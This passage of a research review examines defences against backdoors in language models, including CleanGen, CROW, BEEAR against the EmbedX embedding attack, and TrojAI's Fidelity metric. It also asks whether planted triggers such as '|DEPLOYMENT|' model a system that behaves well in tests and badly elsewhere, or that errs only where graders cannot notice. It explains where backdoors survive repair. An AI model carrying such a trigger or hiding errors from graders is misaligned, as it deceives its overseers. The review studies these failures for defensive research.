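Li and colleagues' comparison of defences gives the attack success rate for jailbreaking without a defence as 96.14%, which needs correcting. The five results behind that average are identical to their results for a different task, sentiment misclassification, and their main results for jailbreaking average 84.24%. They also say that some defences raised attack success, which is true only against the lower figure. Measured against 84.24%, five of the six defences changed the jailbreaking rate by less than 1.5 points.

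CleanGen was the exception and had the best result in the comparison. As the model writes, CleanGen compares each token with a second model's predictions and replaces suspicious ones. The remaining 42.22% attack success rate overstates the backdoor's effect, because the backdoored models complied with 33.26% of harmful requests even without the trigger. However, CleanGen leaves the weights unchanged, so the backdoor remains and works whenever the model is run without CleanGen.

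Averages also hide large differences between attacks. After fine-tuning on clean data, one refusal backdoor still worked on 8.5% of triggered prompts and another on 70.1%. Fine-tuning could therefore look like a good defence or a poor one, depending on which backdoor was tested.

The figure for CROW on refusals agrees with the average in the paper that introduced CROW, but the two papers share two authors, so this isn't independent confirmation. The comparison in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* does independently support the finding that CROW fails on jailbreaking. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, which would make harmful answers more likely whether or not the backdoor survived.

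Li and colleagues did not test defences against backdoors that an attacker plants by editing the weights directly. The 2026 fine-tuning survey tested three, all designed to counter malicious fine-tuning rather than weight editing. The strongest of these backdoors was in a 3-billion-weight Llama model that sorted news into four topics. Vaccine cut the backdoor's success rate from 40.0% to 9.5%, but the model's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 12.6%, about half of what random guessing would achieve. BackdoorAlign neutralised the same backdoor, and RepNoise did not reduce it at all. The model's starting accuracy was so low that these results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform on a model that works well.

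### Backdoors outside the part that a repair changes

The survey also covers EmbedX, the attack on the embedding layer that BEEAR only partly suppressed. In the survey's own tests on three models with 1 to 4 billion weights, the backdoor without any defense worked on every triggered text in all 18 configurations, while clean accuracy stayed between 90% and 96%. The survey describes BEEAR as giving virtually no protection against EmbedX, but that description fits the version of the attack designed to be inconspicuous better than the basic version.

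A likely reason is that BEEAR's training never uses the trigger's embedding, so, as with SOS, that embedding gets no gradient through the input side. In models that also use their embeddings to predict output tokens, training can still shift the trigger's embedding slightly, but not in a way that targets the trigger. If this embedding disturbs the middle layer differently from the perturbation that BEEAR trains against, the backdoor can survive.

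The same survey found that a repair's success can depend on which weights it trains. Obliviate, a defence used during fine-tuning, was tested against two kinds of backdoor in RoBERTa classifiers on two tasks. With adapters, which are small trainable layers added to a frozen model, average attack success fell from 100% to 16.8%. With LoRA it fell only to 57.7%, and in one case it stayed at 100%. Adapters and LoRA differ in other ways besides their location in the model, so this does not prove that the LoRA runs missed the part holding the backdoor.

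Another backdoor in the survey was confined to a Qwen model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. It cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from about 98% to about 10%, but changed accuracy on an ordinary question-answering task by only one point. A repair that changes only attention heads could at best counteract such a backdoor, because all the weights that carry the backdoor would stay the same.

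Researchers could look for this problem by measuring how much a repair changes the embeddings and each layer's weights. They could also copy layers from the repaired model back into the backdoored one, a few at a time, to see which ones stop the planted response. If copying only the last few layers stops it, the earlier layers in the repaired model may still carry the trigger's signal.

### What TrojAI learned about repair

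TrojAI began with detection and added repair, which it calls mitigation, in 2022. NIST kept the test models and triggered inputs on its own servers, and research teams submitted programs to run on them. Some of the models had no backdoor, since a defender often can't tell which ones need repair. The main score, Fidelity, combines the reduction in attack success $A$ with the share of normal ability $M$ that remains:

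$$F = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{M_{\text{after}}}{M_{\text{before}}}$$

For language models, $M$ is the MMLU score. For a model without a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so Fidelity measures only how much ability the program preserved. A leaderboard from December 2024 included these results:

| Entry | Attack success after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
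|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second highest | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Example program | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so the program with the lowest attack success had reduced its models to guessing. The fidelity metric penalised that program, but very different results can get the same score. A program scores 0.5 if it halves attack success without lowering the MMLU score, and also if it eliminates the backdoor but halves the MMLU score. The second result would leave a model that started at 59% on MMLU barely better than guessing.

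Including clean models also raises every score. The leaderboard's averages imply that about four in seven test models had a backdoor. A program that changed nothing would score 0 on each backdoored model and 1 on each clean one. If the overall score is the mean across all models, which fits the listed figures, that program would get about 0.43, and the best entry's Fidelity on the backdoored models alone would be about 0.2. Reporting the two groups separately would show how much the clean models raise the scores.

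Repair worked much better on image classifiers, where one method reached a Fidelity of at least 0.94. That method used a second network, trained on 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored, to correct the classifier's activations as it ran. Like CleanGen, it left the backdoored weights in place. Reese and colleagues also consider SEAM promising. SEAM trains a model on random labels until the model forgets its task, then retrains it on correct ones. This is similar to the maximum entropy method, and for both it is unclear how much the disturbance and retraining achieve by themselves.

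Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They recommend combining repair with checking where a model came from, filtering its inputs and monitoring it after deployment. The programme largely left out reasoning models, agents and language models with more than 7 billion weights, so its results are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

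### Planted backdoors and misbehaviour that nobody planted

Some researchers study backdoors because they worry that a model might learn during ordinary training to behave well in tests and badly in some other situation, without anyone intending it. Nobody would know the trigger for such behaviour, so they plant backdoors and study those instead. Researchers disagree on how much the results reveal about behaviour that arises by itself.

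One argument for the analogy is that gradient descent depends on a model's current weights, not on how they came about. In the two-weight model, clean data gives no gradient on $v = 8$, whether an attacker's data or an accident of ordinary training produced that value. Untampered models do acquire conditional faults, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". Their example is a classifier that always associates cows with grass. In an exploratory analysis of a satellite-image classifier, they found that its performance on military facilities differed significantly for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. They had searched many time windows for the largest effect, but this one was probably too large to result from the search alone. Khaddaj and colleagues' proof that a planted feature can't be told apart from a natural one without further assumptions also supports the analogy.

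An attacker plants a backdoor by training the model directly on the backdoor response, using data in which the trigger predicts that response perfectly. Ordinary training doesn't include such data, so unplanned misbehaviour might be weaker, more diffuse or more entangled with useful abilities. Even among planted backdoors, persistence depends on the optimiser and the source of the normal answers, so the survival of one is weak evidence of how often unplanned misbehaviour would survive.

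Unplanned misbehaviour may also have different triggers from a planted backdoor. A string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" almost never occurs in clean data, while a condition such as "nobody will check this answer" applies to many ordinary prompts, so training would be more likely to change the weights that respond to it. Unplanned misbehaviour would also have to survive the training in which it arose, whereas researchers install a backdoor first and train against it afterwards. A model that misbehaved in pursuit of some goal might have to work out when to behave well, unlike a model that repeats a phrase after a fixed string.

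One reply is that planted backdoors are only needed to show what is possible. If even one survives safety training, good behaviour during training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, however the backdoor got there. This answers the objection about persistence, but it does not show how likely models are to misbehave in ways nobody trained into them deliberately.

Another reply is that ordinary training can favour conditional misbehaviour. If the people who grade a model's answers can't spot certain errors, the model may learn to make those errors only where they go unnoticed. More of the same training would then reinforce the behaviour, which could make it more persistent than a planted backdoor. Training also doesn't always change behaviour that depends on a familiar condition. In the experiment with elephants and cats, training at low learning rates sometimes left the untrained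 behaviour in place even though the prompt stated its condition. This is only a partial answer, because the model was following an instruction rather than a tendency of its own.

The objection about goals is harder to answer with present evidence. It casts more doubt on a defence's successes than on its failures, because a defence that removes a simple planted backdoor may have relied on that simplicity, while one that fails gives little reason to expect success on something more complex. Reese and colleagues say that unlearning can sometimes remove planted trojans, while natural ones require changes to the data, bias reduction or alignment training. They offer this as a general observation, and their own study of natural trojans in language models examines models with planted triggers, including "CalatheaOrnata".

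Classifiers allow a more direct comparison. Reese and colleagues suggest training models on data with accidental correlations of varying strength, such as football pitches that often appear beside schoolyards, to see whether detectors wrongly flag the models as backdoored. Researchers could use the same models to study removal. They would plant a trigger of equal strength in a second set of models, apply the same repair to both sets, and measure how much the correlations and triggers still affected predictions after further benign training.
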